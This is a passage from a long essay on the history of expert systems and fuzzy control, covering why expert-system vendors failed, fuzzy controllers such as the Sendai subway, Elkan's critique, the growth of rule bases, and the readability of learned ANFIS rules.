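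Companies were still adopting expert systems while early ones disappeared. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. This count probably makes the technology look more successful than it was, since people rarely publish articles about systems they have switched off.

The firms that sold tools for building expert systems did much worse than the firms that used them. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), a review in a trade newsletter, describes several hundred larger systems and several thousand smaller ones in use, and customers who were gaining confidence. But several vendors had gone out of business, and those that made tools in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, had learned that very few companies wanted them.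 Vendors sold about 4,500 mid-priced tools in 1989, for around $30 million, while the newsletter had predicted sales of 7,000. Mainframe tools brought in about $22 million more. Gill mentions a forecast of a $4 billion market that was too high by a factor of about ten.

The newsletter forecast that 1991 and 1992 would be even better, though it described its methods as "less than scientific". Its editor, Paul Harmon, later changed his mind about the market.

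### The founders' disagreement

Harmon was one of the pioneers at the 2018 meeting, along with Feigenbaum, Lenat and founders of several of the vendors. The moderator, Burton Grad, a software industry veteran, pressed them on why expert systems hadn't become an industry worth many billions of dollars, as relational databases had. Those databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems.

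Feigenbaum quoted the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan as saying, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Lenat put more of the blame on the tools. He had advised Inference, whose product ART had sophisticated reasoning features. He said customers generally began by turning those features off because they did not understand them. He thought the vendors should first have used expert systems to make expert systems easier to build.

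Several founders blamed management. Feigenbaum said that AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. The historian Thomas Haigh was not convinced, pointing out that most technology companies fail and many have weak leaders, but some database company was going to succeed anyway. Bad management can explain why a particular company collapsed, but not why no competitor took its place.

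Harmon argued that there had never been enough demand. The sellers of cheap tools for personal computers and of mainframe tools were not academics, he said, and their markets faded at the same time as everyone else's. Brad Allen of Inference added that government money had given a misleading impression of demand. His company took in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but the buyers were early adopters who wanted to try it out. Vendors often failed to sell to the departments that ran companies' main computers. Feigenbaum recalled that a manager at Shell thought he was crazy for wanting to install Lisp on the company's machine.

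Lenat and Friedland rejected the idea that there was no market, and some applications support their view. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a program that looked for fraud and mismanagement in the accounts of car dealers who borrowed from General Motors' finance company. Shortly before the program's trial release, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on the dealer's earlier accounts and found that it would have detected the problem about a year before the bankruptcy. But Brown added that such projects required Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

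These accounts conflict less if knowledge was the main expense. A company that bought a database already had records to put in it, but one that bought an expert-system tool got an inference engine with no rules, and then had to pay skilled people to find and write them. Smith suggested that the tools did little to help with finding and writing rules, which was most of the work. Feigenbaum agreed that the vendors had been "selling reasoning, not answers." Customers wanted answers to particular problems, but each answer needed its own project, and Haigh noted that such a business is hard to expand.

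The panel's explanations for the decline did not include the readability of the rules.

### What replaced them

Expert systems lost ground around 1990 mostly to ordinary software. Neural networks could not have displaced them then, because the deep-learning boom that began with AlexNet came about two decades later. Feigenbaum recalled that visitors from the database company Oracle attended his day-long course on expert systems in the mid-1980s and had decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the same thing into their own product. The expert-system vendor Inference moved into software for managing customer relations, and IntelliCorp switched to object-oriented programming, a general method of organising code. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a banker's recollections of working with these companies, calls that method a better fit for IntelliCorp's product. Some of the work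 also went back to people. At Schlumberger, where Smith ran knowledge management, groups of specialists who advised one another proved more useful than programs that tried to capture what they knew.

This weakens the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that interpretable systems lost to opaque ones. In business they lost largely to conventional programs, which were also written by hand and which programmers could read. Opaque networks had their major successes later and mostly in other areas, such as image and speech recognition. Rich Sutton uses such tasks to argue that learning with more computation works better than building in human knowledge.

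Rules also survived in business-rule engines, which apply an organization's policies to individual cases such as loan applications. Many banks and government agencies adopted these engines in the 2000s. Harmon said that the vendors were all former expert-system companies. The customers' staff took procedures from manuals and rulebooks and wrote them as if-then rules for an inference engine. Harmon said the bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules. Neuron Data, one of the vendors from the 1980s, developed a rule engine called Blaze Advisor. The credit-scoring company FICO acquired it in 2002 and was still selling it in the 2020s.

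Tax software is the kind of expert system that most people have used. Friedland named TurboTax as a consumer product in the expert-system tradition. Engineers at Intuit, which makes TurboTax, explained in 2020 that the program represents American and Canadian tax rules as a large graph of linked calculations. It uses the graph to work out what information is missing, as MYCIN did when choosing its next question, and to explain to users how it arrived at a result.

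Harmon pointed out that this kind of knowledge is easy to capture because somebody has already written it down. Nobody has to draw it out of a specialist case by case, as PUFF's builders did, and language models can now help turn laws and company manuals into rules. The rules still need upkeep, because tax law changes every year just as Digital's catalogue did. But a bank or a tax authority has good reason to pay for it, because it needs decisions that follow the written rules exactly and that it can justify afterwards.

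## How fuzzy controllers work, and why they stayed small

Fuzzy controllers, which also use if-then rules, were spreading around 1990 while makers of expert-system tools were going out of business. Engineers used them in trains, washing machines, camcorders and car transmissions. Anyone could read the rules, and the controllers worked well. But most had only a few inputs and fewer than 100 rules, and engineers had trouble building larger ones. If readable rules caused that trouble, fuzzy control is good evidence for pessimists about interpretable AI.

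### From words to a power setting

Fuzzy logic deals with words that have no sharp boundary. A room doesn't stop being cold at exactly 18°C. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, proposed treating membership of a category such as "cold" as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. A membership function is the curve that gives the degree for each temperature. *Fuzzy Logic Concepts, Developments and Implementation* (Saatchi, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 37 mph, which is "medium" to degree 0.5 and "high" to degree 0.25. These degrees measure how well each word fits a known speed, so they are not probabilities.

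Rules often combine several conditions, so fuzzy logic needs its own versions of "and", "or" and "not". Usually, "and" takes the minimum of the degrees, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1.

Suppose a heater has these rules:

1. If the room is cold and its temperature is steady, set the power to 80%.
2. If the room is mild and its temperature is steady, set the power to 30%.
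3. If the room is hot or a window is open, set the power to 0%.

The thermometer reads 16°C. The degree of "cold" falls in a straight line from 1 at 12°C to 0 at 22°C, so the room is cold to degree 0.6. The degree of "mild" rises in a straight line from 0 at 13°C to 1 at 23°C, so the room is mild to degree 0.3. The temperature has hardly changed, so it is steady to degree 0.9. Rule 1 fires (applies) with a strength of min(0.6, 0.9) = 0.6, and rule 2 with a strength of min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3. The room is not hot at all and the windows are shut, so rule 3 has a strength of max(0, 0) = 0.

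The heater needs a single setting. The controller gets one by averaging the outputs, weighted by the strength of each rule:

power = (0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 30) / (0.6 + 0.3) = 57 / 0.9 = 63.3%

If the room warms to 17°C, the strengths change to 0.5 and 0.4, and the power falls to 57.8%. Two ordinary rules with a cut-off between 16°C and 17°C would switch the heater straight from 80% to 30%.

Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019), in *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems*, distinguish two main types of fuzzy rule by what comes after "then". In a Takagi-Sugeno rule, that part is a number or a formula. The heater's rules are the simplest Takagi-Sugeno rules because each output is a fixed number. Rule 1 could instead set the power to 160 − 5 × temperature, which also gives 80% at 16°C but rises as the room gets colder.

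The output of a Mamdani rule is itself a fuzzy set, such as "high power". The controller cuts off each output curve at the strength of its rule, combines what remains, and finds the centre of the resulting area. If "high power" is a triangle from 60% to 100% and "low power" is one from 10% to 50%, the heater would run at 61.1%. This is a little lower than the weighted average because a triangle cut at 0.6 has less than twice the area of the same triangle cut at 0.3.

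Ojha and colleagues consider Mamdani rules easier to interpret and Takagi-Sugeno rules better at accurately matching a desired behaviour. Choosing Takagi-Sugeno rules for their accuracy therefore means giving up a little interpretability, although both types are far more readable than a neural network.

### The steam engine

*Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974) describes the first fuzzy controller, which ran a small steam engine in a London laboratory. According to *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985), Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian originally wanted a program that would learn to control the engine by itself, without rules written by them, but the engine ran out of water before the program learned to do so.

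Mamdani and Assilian gave the program a human operator's rules to start from, and used Zadeh's method to turn the operator's words into calculations. One rule was, in effect, to cut the heat sharply if the pressure was far above its target and not already falling fairly fast. Mamdani and Assilian wrote in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999) that the rules did "far better than expected".

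Gaines and Shaw report that the rules compared well with a carefully tuned PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the standard method in industry. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. When the learning program took over from the operator's rules, it only found worse strategies. Mamdani and two other colleagues later made learning work by adding rules about how to change the rules, and the program then reached a strategy similar to the one in the operator's instructions.

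The knowledge acquisition bottleneck hardly slowed this work, because an operator watches a few dials, adjusts a few valves and soon sees the result. Some of the rules already existed on paper. Gaines and Shaw quote a rule from a lime kiln training manual, under which operators increase the fan speed and the fuel rate when the burning zone is "slightly low" in temperature. Engineers in many countries repeated Mamdani and Assilian's success on other machines, including pig-iron smelters that people had thought impossible to automate. By 1976 industry was taking an interest, and Mamdani and Brian Gaines held a workshop whose proceedings, *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (1976), contain about eight papers on fuzzy control.

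### The Sendai subway

The best-known fuzzy controller began running subway trains in Sendai, Japan, in 1987. Seiji Yasunobu, one of its developers at Hitachi, described the system in *Application of Fuzzy Theory for a Real System* (Yasunobu, 1988). *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002), an English version of a 1983 paper, explains the method for stopping a train at a platform.

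Stopping a train accurately is difficult because the brakes are unpredictable. The driver or computer selects one of several brake settings, called notches, but the deceleration can differ from the nominal value by about 30%, depending on the brake pads, the air pressure and the weight of the train. Slopes add more error. Existing automatic systems used PID control to follow a planned speed curve, and kept changing the notch to stay on it. A skilled driver could stop in the right place with fewer notch changes, which made the ride smoother.

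The Hitachi program imitated the driver. Every tenth of a second, it predicted where the train would stop if the notch stayed the same or moved one, two or three steps in either direction. It used membership functions to grade each option on the accuracy of the stop and the comfort of the ride. One rule was to keep the current notch if the train had reached the braking zone and would stop well without a change. There were nine rules, counting each possible step separately. The program followed the rule with the highest grade instead of averaging the rules' outputs as the heater did.

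Yasunobu and colleagues compared the fuzzy controller with PID control in simulations that varied the slope and brake strength. The fuzzy controller changed the notch about half as often and stopped the train within 10 cm of the target. PID control was better at following a set speed curve, but the engineers did not think this mattered to passengers.

In 1993 Bart Kosko and Satoru Isaka wrote in *Scientific American* that the Sendai controller had outperformed both human operators and conventional automatic controllers. According to the passage that Abramovitch (1994) quotes in *Some Crisp Thoughts on Fuzzy Logic*, the evidence for its advantage over conventional control again came from simulations. In them, the fuzzy controller gave a more comfortable ride, shortened journeys and used 10% less energy.

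These tests are evidence that the controller was good, but they do not show that fuzzy logic was the reason. The PID controller had to follow a fixed speed curve, while the fuzzy controller predicted the stopping point directly and re-estimated the strength of the brakes along the way. A conventional program that made the same predictions might have done just as well.

Abramovitch, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, had the same complaint about other products. Fuzzy washing machines had an optical sensor that older machines lacked, which measured how dirty the water was. A prize-winning Whirlpool refrigerator used 29% less energy than the government standard, but one of its engineers estimated that fuzzy logic saved about 3.5%. Abramovitch compared such claims to cooking one potato in an ordinary oven and another in a microwave with a fuzzy controller, then crediting the controller for the shorter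 cooking time. A fair test would give both controllers the same sensors, processor and sampling rate (the number of measurements per second), and change only the program. Abramovitch had never seen a published comparison that did this.

### Elkan's analysis and the replies

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to identify what made fuzzy controllers successful in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1993). The next year, the magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version under the same title, with replies from supporters and critics. In this exchange, Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) debate whether fuzzy logic is sound and how much credit it deserves for the controllers' success.

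Elkan found that nearly all the controllers in use had five features in common:

1. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20.
2. They did not chain rules, so no rule used another rule's conclusion as a condition.
3. Their rules linked sensor readings directly to machine settings, without a model of causes.
4. Engineers or learning algorithms, including neural-network methods, had tuned the numbers in the rules and curves.
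5. They used fuzzy operators such as minimum and maximum.

Elkan credited the first four features for the controllers' success and considered the fuzzy operators inessential. He thought that other rule systems with adjustable numbers would have worked as well. Anyone who improves a complex system has to work out which part caused a bad result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. This is easy in a small controller without chaining. If the heater makes a room too warm at 17°C, only two rules are active, so an engineer can lower one of their outputs slightly and check the result. In a program like MYCIN, the error could lie anywhere in a chain of rules.

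To see whether fuzzy logic worked outside control, he searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of a working expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. One reason, he argued, is that fuzzy logic combines evidence by fixed rules, regardless of what the evidence is about. Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule takes the lower value, so "watermelon" gets 0.5, although the two signs reinforce each other and should give more. George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that this confuses strength of evidence with degree of truth, which is all that fuzzy logic is meant to express. Their objection is fair, but expert systems need to weigh evidence, so the example still helps explain why builders of expert systems seldom used fuzzy logic.

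Elkan also proved a theorem that annoyed many of the respondents. It assumes the minimum, maximum and "1 minus" operators, and assumes that logically equivalent sentences always have the same degree of truth. In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B". Suppose A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4. Then:

- "not (A and not B)" has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8
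- "B, or neither A nor B" has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6

The assumptions require the two degrees to be equal, so A and B cannot have these values. Elkan showed that the degree of B must always equal either the degree of A or 1 minus that degree. The whole system can therefore contain only two different truth values, which defeats the purpose of fuzzy logic.

Many respondents answered that fuzzy logic does not treat those two sentences as equivalent, so the theorem does not apply to it. This is a good answer formally, and B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University agreed that it was reasonable, but he expected such a logic to be awkward in practice. Elkan accepted that the theorem made no difference to existing controllers, because they do not chain rules and their builders do not use formal logic to rewrite the rules. He expected it to matter as the systems grew. He also expected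 larger fuzzy systems to have the other problems of expert systems, such as costly maintenance, gaps in the rules and inconsistent conclusions from long chains of reasoning.

Mamdani replied that there was no paradox. He argued that a successful controller does not prove fuzzy logic right, just as successful logic circuits do not prove that George Boole was right about how people think. He thought fuzzy control succeeded because changing one fuzzy rule affects only nearby conditions, whereas changing one number in a PID controller affects its behaviour everywhere. Fuzzy sets blend the regions smoothly. He also accused Elkan of treating simplicity as a defect. Elkan replied that he considered simplicity vital to the controllers' success and was only worried about what would happen when they lost it.

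Zadeh complained that Elkan had confused two meanings of "fuzzy logic". The narrow meaning is a logic with many truth values, which plays a very small part in control. The broad meaning covers everything built on sets without sharp boundaries, including fuzzy control. Zadeh argued that overlapping categories let a few rules describe a relationship that would otherwise need many. He said there were few fuzzy expert systems because replacing an expert is harder than replacing a machine operator, whatever the method. He named some, including Cadiag-2, a medical diagnosis program. Elkan looked them up and found that Cadiag-2 was still in clinical trials, another was a programming language, and the papers on a securities-trading system reported only tests.

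Mamdani and Elkan differ in tone, but both attribute the success of fuzzy control to separate rules that engineers can adjust one at a time. In a small controller, the same rules also make the system interpretable in Lipton's strictest sense, because a person can use them to calculate its output by hand.

### The debate of 1998

Zadeh defended fuzzy control again at a major control conference in 1998. His opponent was Michael Athans, a specialist in optimal control, which uses a mathematical model to calculate the best control action. The two were close friends, and Zadeh had served on Athans's thesis committee. *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate* (Abramovitch, 1999) gives an eyewitness account.

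Athans argued that conventional methods would beat fuzzy control on any standard problem. He said that fuzzy rules copy a human operator, and that people are often poor controllers, which is why control theory exists. He compared adding fuzzy logic to a good conventional controller to having a donkey push a Ferrari down the highway. Zadeh did not contest the claim about standard problems, a choice Abramovitch had noticed before the debate. He wanted to talk about tasks such as parking a car, which people do well but which are hard to describe with equations. He saw fuzzy control as an addition to conventional control, not a replacement.

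Reza Langari, a member of the panel, asked Athans whether fuzzy control at least made the controller's meaning transparent to people. Athans said this might be true for simple problems but asked how anyone could extend it to large systems with many variables. Zadeh replied that Athans was trivialising the work of many people, and pointed to the books and papers on the subject. Abramovitch was unimpressed by this kind of argument, because the number of papers is little evidence of whether they solve the problem. The machine-learning researcher Eyke Hüllermeier later questioned the claim of transparency for fuzzy models in general.

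Another panellist, Karl Åström, asked whether engineers could design good controllers without differential equations. Zadeh said that the designer had a fuzzy model in mind instead. The rules alone therefore give a limited explanation. The steam-engine rule is to cut the heat, but it leaves out how heat produces pressure, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out the effect on children's teeth. Someone who had only the rules could follow every step of the calculation but couldn't tell whether the rules would work on a different engine.

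Abramovitch thought that Athans was right about performance but had missed why people bought fuzzy products. Nobody would design an optimal controller for a vacuum cleaner. A cheap sensor and a few simple rules made such machines noticeably better than ones with no automatic adjustment, and customers would not notice a further 10–20% improvement. He compared fuzzy control to early personal computers, which were worse than larger machines but opened new markets, and predicted that fuzzy control would eventually overtake conventional control commercially.

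### The rule explosion

Athans's question about large systems has a mathematical basis. Suppose a controller describes each input with m terms, such as "very cold", "cold", "mild", "warm" and "hot". With one input, it needs m rules to cover every case. With two, it needs a rule for each pair of terms, which makes m × m rules. Each further input multiplies the number by m, so a complete rule base for n inputs needs mⁿ rules.

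With five terms per input, two inputs need 5² = 25 rules, which fit on one page. Six inputs need 15,625, more than twice as many as XCON had after seven years. Ten inputs need 9,765,625, which would take an engineer more than 55 years to write at one rule a minute, eight hours a day, every day.

In his closing reply, Elkan pointed out that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs and also rises with the precision required. Going from five terms per input to ten, to draw finer distinctions, multiplies the rule base by 4 for two inputs, but by 1,024 for ten. Klir and Yuan had defended fuzzy controllers as universal approximators, which can match any continuous function as closely as desired if given enough rules. Elkan answered that polynomials and neural networks can do this too, and that what matters is how many rules are enough. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research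 Center credited fuzzy sets with keeping rule bases small, because each term covers a wide range of values. Elkan doubted that this could reduce the number of rules by more than a factor of about ten. That reduction would still leave nearly a million rules for ten inputs with five terms each.

This growth comes from dividing the inputs into a grid and treating every cell separately, not from making the rules readable. A table of unlabelled numbers would be unreadable, but it would also need 9,765,625 entries to cover every combination of five levels on ten inputs. A neural network avoids the grid because each unit adds up its weighted inputs, so an extra input adds only one weight to each unit in the first layer.

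Readable rules can also avoid a complete grid because, as Ojha and colleagues note, a rule need not mention every input. The heater's rule to switch off when a window is open covers every temperature. But someone has to know which inputs each rule can leave out. An operator may know this for a steam engine with a few dials, but it becomes much harder to judge as the number of inputs grows.

### Smaller rule bases and their drawbacks

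Designers can limit this growth by arranging the rules in a hierarchy. The first unit combines two inputs into an intermediate result, the next combines that result with a third input, and so on. Ten inputs need nine two-input units. If every input and intermediate result has five terms, each unit has 25 rules, so the total is 9 × 25 = 225.

In the 1990s, William Combs, a Boeing engineer, proposed the more drastic solution of giving each rule only one input. Ten inputs with five terms each then need only 50 rules. The justification is that, in ordinary logic, "if A and B, then C" is equivalent to "if A then C, or if B then C".

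| Inputs (five terms each) | Complete grid | Hierarchy of two-input units | Combs method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 50 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 225 | 50 |

Both methods restrict what the controller can do. A hierarchy works well if the intermediate results are good summaries. For example, an air conditioner might combine temperature and humidity into "discomfort" and use only that in later rules. But a later rule to prevent mould would need the humidity itself, which can't be recovered from "discomfort". The engineer can feed humidity in again, but that requires more rules.

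Intermediate results may also have no natural meaning. "Discomfort" is a sensible name for one, but people probably have no word for a combination of fan speed and outdoor pressure. A rule about that combination would only look readable, and the system would lose what Lipton calls decomposability. A hierarchy also brings back chaining, which makes errors harder to trace, as Elkan had warned.

Berenji cited hierarchical controllers as evidence that fuzzy systems could handle harder problems. Michio Sugeno's group in Tokyo had built one for a helicopter, which is very difficult to fly automatically. Berenji also argued that depth was a poor measure of complexity, because engineers often merge a chain of two rules into a single rule with both conditions. That works for a single chain, but an engineer who merged all the rules in a hierarchy this way could end up back at the complete grid, with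 one rule for every combination of inputs.

The Combs method loses interactions between inputs. Its logical justification does not hold for control, because a fuzzy controller uses the strength of a condition to weight an output. If A is true to degree 0.9 and B to degree 0.1, the rule "if A and B, then C" has a strength of 0.1. After the method splits the rule by input, "if A, then C" has a strength of 0.9.

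Suppose the heater should run at 100% when the room is cold and the window is shut, and at 0% otherwise. If the degrees for each input add up to 1, the output of the one-input rules is the sum of a contribution from the temperature and a contribution from the window. The contributions of "cold" and "shut" must add up to 100, and those of "warm" and "open" to 0, so all four add up to 100. But "cold" and "open" must add up to 0, and so must "warm" and "shut", so all four also add up to 0. No choice of numbers can do both. A complete grid handles this case with four rules.

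A controller with few inputs can use the complete grid and avoid these compromises. For a controller with many inputs, engineers had to find a good structure for each problem, and fuzzy logic did not supply one.

### Fuzzy control in industry

Fuzzy control never displaced PID control. An overview by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019, originally 2011) describes PID as still dominant in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. PID works reasonably well in most applications, is easy to tune and generally needs no process model. Model predictive control is the most successful advanced method in those industries. It uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the effects of possible actions, chooses the best sequence, carries out the first step and repeats the calculation. The Sendai controller also predicted the results of its options and picked the best, but it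 graded them with a driver's rules.

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) surveyed its industry committee in 2018 under its chair, Tariq Samad. The committee had about 80 members, most of whom worked in industry or had spent most of their careers there. IFAC (2019) reports the share of respondents who thought each method had had a high impact, and the share who expected it to have one five years later:

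| Method | High impact in 2018 | Expected five years later |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
| "Intelligent control" | 24% | 59% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

The survey has no separate entry for fuzzy control, which usually counts as "intelligent control" along with neural networks and other methods, so fuzzy control's share was probably below 24%. Hopes for neural networks could explain much of the expected rise to 59%. The survey records one committee's opinions, not the number of controllers in use, and has little information on household appliances, where Abramovitch expected fuzzy control to do best.

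Researchers still study fuzzy control, often in combination with PID control, its long-standing competitor. Mohindru (2024), in *Review on PID, fuzzy and hybrid fuzzy PID controllers*, covers such combinations for chemical plants whose behaviour is hard to describe with linear equations.

The survey offers little evidence that readable rules held fuzzy control back. Robust, nonlinear and adaptive control use advanced mathematics that few plant operators could follow, and they scored about as low as "intelligent control". The two leading methods are also easier to understand than a neural network. A PID controller has three adjustable numbers, each with a clear role, and the model in model predictive control is typically a set of equations relating quantities engineers can name, such as temperatures and flow rates.

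## What learning from data did to fuzzy rules

Engineers tuned the first fuzzy controllers by hand, changing a curve or an output and then checking how the machine behaved. In 1993 Jyh-Shing Roger Jang, a researcher at Berkeley, published ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which automated this tuning. It is a neuro-fuzzy system, meaning that an algorithm fits its curves and outputs to example data much as it would fit the weights of a neural network.

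Neuro-fuzzy systems keep the if-then rules but learn them from data, so people don't need to write them. If writing rules by hand was what held the older systems back, learned fuzzy rules should scale much better and still be readable.

### The five layers of ANFIS

Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, describe ANFIS as a network with five layers. Suppose it sets a heater's power from the room temperature, now 18°C, and the outdoor temperature, now 5°C. It has two Takagi-Sugeno rules:

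- If the room is cold and the outdoor temperature is low, power = 120 − 2 × room − 2 × outdoor.
- If the room is mild and the outdoor temperature is medium, power = 60 − room − 2 × outdoor.

The layers then work as follows:

1. The first layer applies the membership functions. Say the room is cold to degree 0.5 and mild to degree 0.9, and the outdoor temperature is low to degree 0.6 and medium to degree 0.5.
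2. The second layer multiplies the degrees in each rule to get the rule's strength, where many hand-written controllers take the minimum. The strengths are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
3. The third layer divides each strength by the total, 0.75. The rules get shares of 0.4 and 0.6.
4. The fourth layer works out each rule's formula and multiplies it by the rule's share. The formulas give 74 and 32, so the results are 29.6 and 19.2.
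5. The fifth layer adds these up and sets the power to 48.8%.

Only the first and fourth layers contain numbers that training can adjust, and ANFIS alternates between them. It first keeps the curves fixed, which also fixes the shares. Each training example then gives an equation that adds up the formulas' unknown coefficients, each multiplied by a known number. Least squares finds the best coefficients in one step. ANFIS then keeps the coefficients fixed and adjusts the position and width of each curve by gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error also used to train neural networks. Jang and Sun report that learning would have taken ten times as long without least squares.

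Learning from data removed the work of writing the rules, but the number of rules in a grid still grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A system of this kind with two inputs and three Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves per input has 39 numbers to learn. Its six curves each have a centre and a width, which makes 12, and its nine possible rules have three coefficients each, which makes 27. With ten inputs, there are still only 60 curve numbers, but the grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules with 11 coefficients each, or 649,539 coefficients in total. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the MATLAB version of ANFIS, advises having at least as many training examples as adjustable numbers, so this system would need about 650,000 examples. The guide recommends grids only for systems with fewer than six inputs.

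Within that limit, ANFIS's learned rules could do better than the opaque neural networks of its day. Jang and Sun tested it on a chaotic series generated by an equation, with four past values as inputs and 500 training examples. ANFIS had 16 rules and 104 adjustable parameters. Its typical error was 0.7% of the series' standard deviation, compared with 2% for an ordinary neural network with five times as many parameters (about 540) and 4% for a polynomial. This was a favourable test, because the series was noise-free and the figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper.

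### A fuzzy system that is also a neural network

The network in that comparison had the usual design, in which each unit adds up weighted inputs. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit instead has a centre and responds most strongly to inputs near that centre. The output is a sum or average of the units' values, weighted by how strongly they respond. Jang and Sun (1993) showed in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems* that, under certain conditions, such a network and a fuzzy system compute the same function.

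The reason is a property of Gaussian curves. Suppose a rule has two conditions, whose curves have centres a and b and the same width σ. Multiplying the degrees gives:

exp(−(x − a)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(y − b)² / 2σ²) = exp(−[(x − a)² + (y − b)²] / 2σ²)

The right-hand side depends only on the distance between the input (x, y) and the point (a, b), so it is exactly the response of a radial basis unit centred at that point. The equivalence also requires that there is one unit per rule, that each rule outputs a constant, and that both systems combine outputs in the same way.

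This kind of network was never very opaque. A person can read one of its units as "inputs close to 18°C indoors and 5°C outdoors call for 50% power". The fuzzy version does the same arithmetic but adds the words "cold" and "low", which are useful only if the curves match what people mean by them, and nothing in the arithmetic ensures that. The equivalence doesn't extend to deep networks, whose later units respond to combinations of earlier ones.

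The match between a fuzzy system and its equivalent network can fail as soon as training starts. Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks"*, take a fuzzy system with two inputs, two curves per input and four rules. The rule for hot and dry conditions and the rule for hot and humid conditions use the same curve for "hot". Because the rules share curves in this way, the four units in the equivalent network sit at the corners of a rectangle. Training moves each unit separately, so they no longer form a rectangle. Turning the trained network back into fuzzy rules takes eight curves instead of four, including two different definitions of "hot".

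Andersen and colleagues proposed forcing the units to stay on a grid. Jang replied that the original result was about what the two systems compute, not how they change during training. He added that the equivalence could still hold after training if each rule had its own curves. That is mathematically correct, but giving each rule its own curves removes the shared vocabulary that lets a person read the rules together. Separate curves also became the usual way to avoid the rule explosion, because a program can place a few rules where the data lie instead of filling a grid.

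### How "low" loses its meaning

ANFIS with a grid keeps one curve per word, but training can move that curve anywhere. Suppose "low" starts with its centre at 10°C and "medium" at 20°C, each with a width of 4. Training might then move "low" to 16°C with a width of 6, and "medium" to 18°C with a width of 7.

| Temperature | "Low" before | "Medium" before | "Low" after | "Medium" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
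| 10°C | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 15°C | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 20°C | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

After training, 20°C counts as "low" to a higher degree than 10°C. The system may still be more accurate than before, because least squares can fit formulas that exploit the small differences between the two curves. The wording of the rules stays the same, so someone who reads only the rules would not notice the problem.

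Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this, and *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) reviews them. It separates structural interpretability, which depends on the number and length of the rules, from semantic interpretability, which depends on whether each curve fits its name. One test of semantic interpretability finds the highest degree to which any single value belongs to both of two neighbouring curves. In the example above, this rises from 0.46 to 0.99. Other tests check that the curves cover every possible input, or measure how far each curve has moved from its original position.

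A designer can apply such tests after training, by merging curves that have become too similar and removing unnecessary rules. This limits the choice to simplified versions of one trained system. Evolutionary algorithms can search for many systems with different balances of accuracy and readability, but they need a lot of computation. Another method needs less computation and adds a penalty for overlapping curves to the error that training reduces. The designer then has to choose the size of the penalty, and some good compromises can't be found with any size.

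Khaled and colleagues handle accuracy and separation in different steps. In each round of training, their program fits the rule outputs by least squares, adjusts the curves to reduce the error, and then moves the centres of neighbouring curves towards a chosen separation. They also replaced the Gaussian curves, because narrow Gaussians can make training unstable, so designers who care most about accuracy often start with wide ones, which overlap more. Across 5,032 trained models on nine datasets, the program consistently reached the chosen separation, with accuracy competitive with plain ANFIS and a version that uses a penalty. They did not compare it with the best opaque methods. Well-separated curves can also still have the wrong meaning, since a curve for "low" temperature could be centred at 30°C and be distinct from its neighbours.

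### Hüllermeier's two arguments

Eyke Hüllermeier, who has worked in both fuzzy logic and machine learning, doubts that fuzzy rules suit learning from data at all. His first argument, in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017), is that they scale poorly. Each rule covers a small, roughly box-shaped region of the possible inputs, and rules can't easily express that some variables are irrelevant to others. He therefore expects the number of rules to grow exponentially, or nearly so, with the number of variables, whether a program starts from a grid or from clusters in the data.

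Hüllermeier argues that methods that do scale exploit independence between variables or build up abstractions in layers. His examples are deep neural networks and graphical models, which include Bayesian networks. Fuzzy rules can also form hierarchies, but he considers these hard to design, little used in practice and potentially even harder to interpret. He prefers fuzzy pattern trees, in which each branching point combines its inputs with one simple function instead of a whole set of rules.

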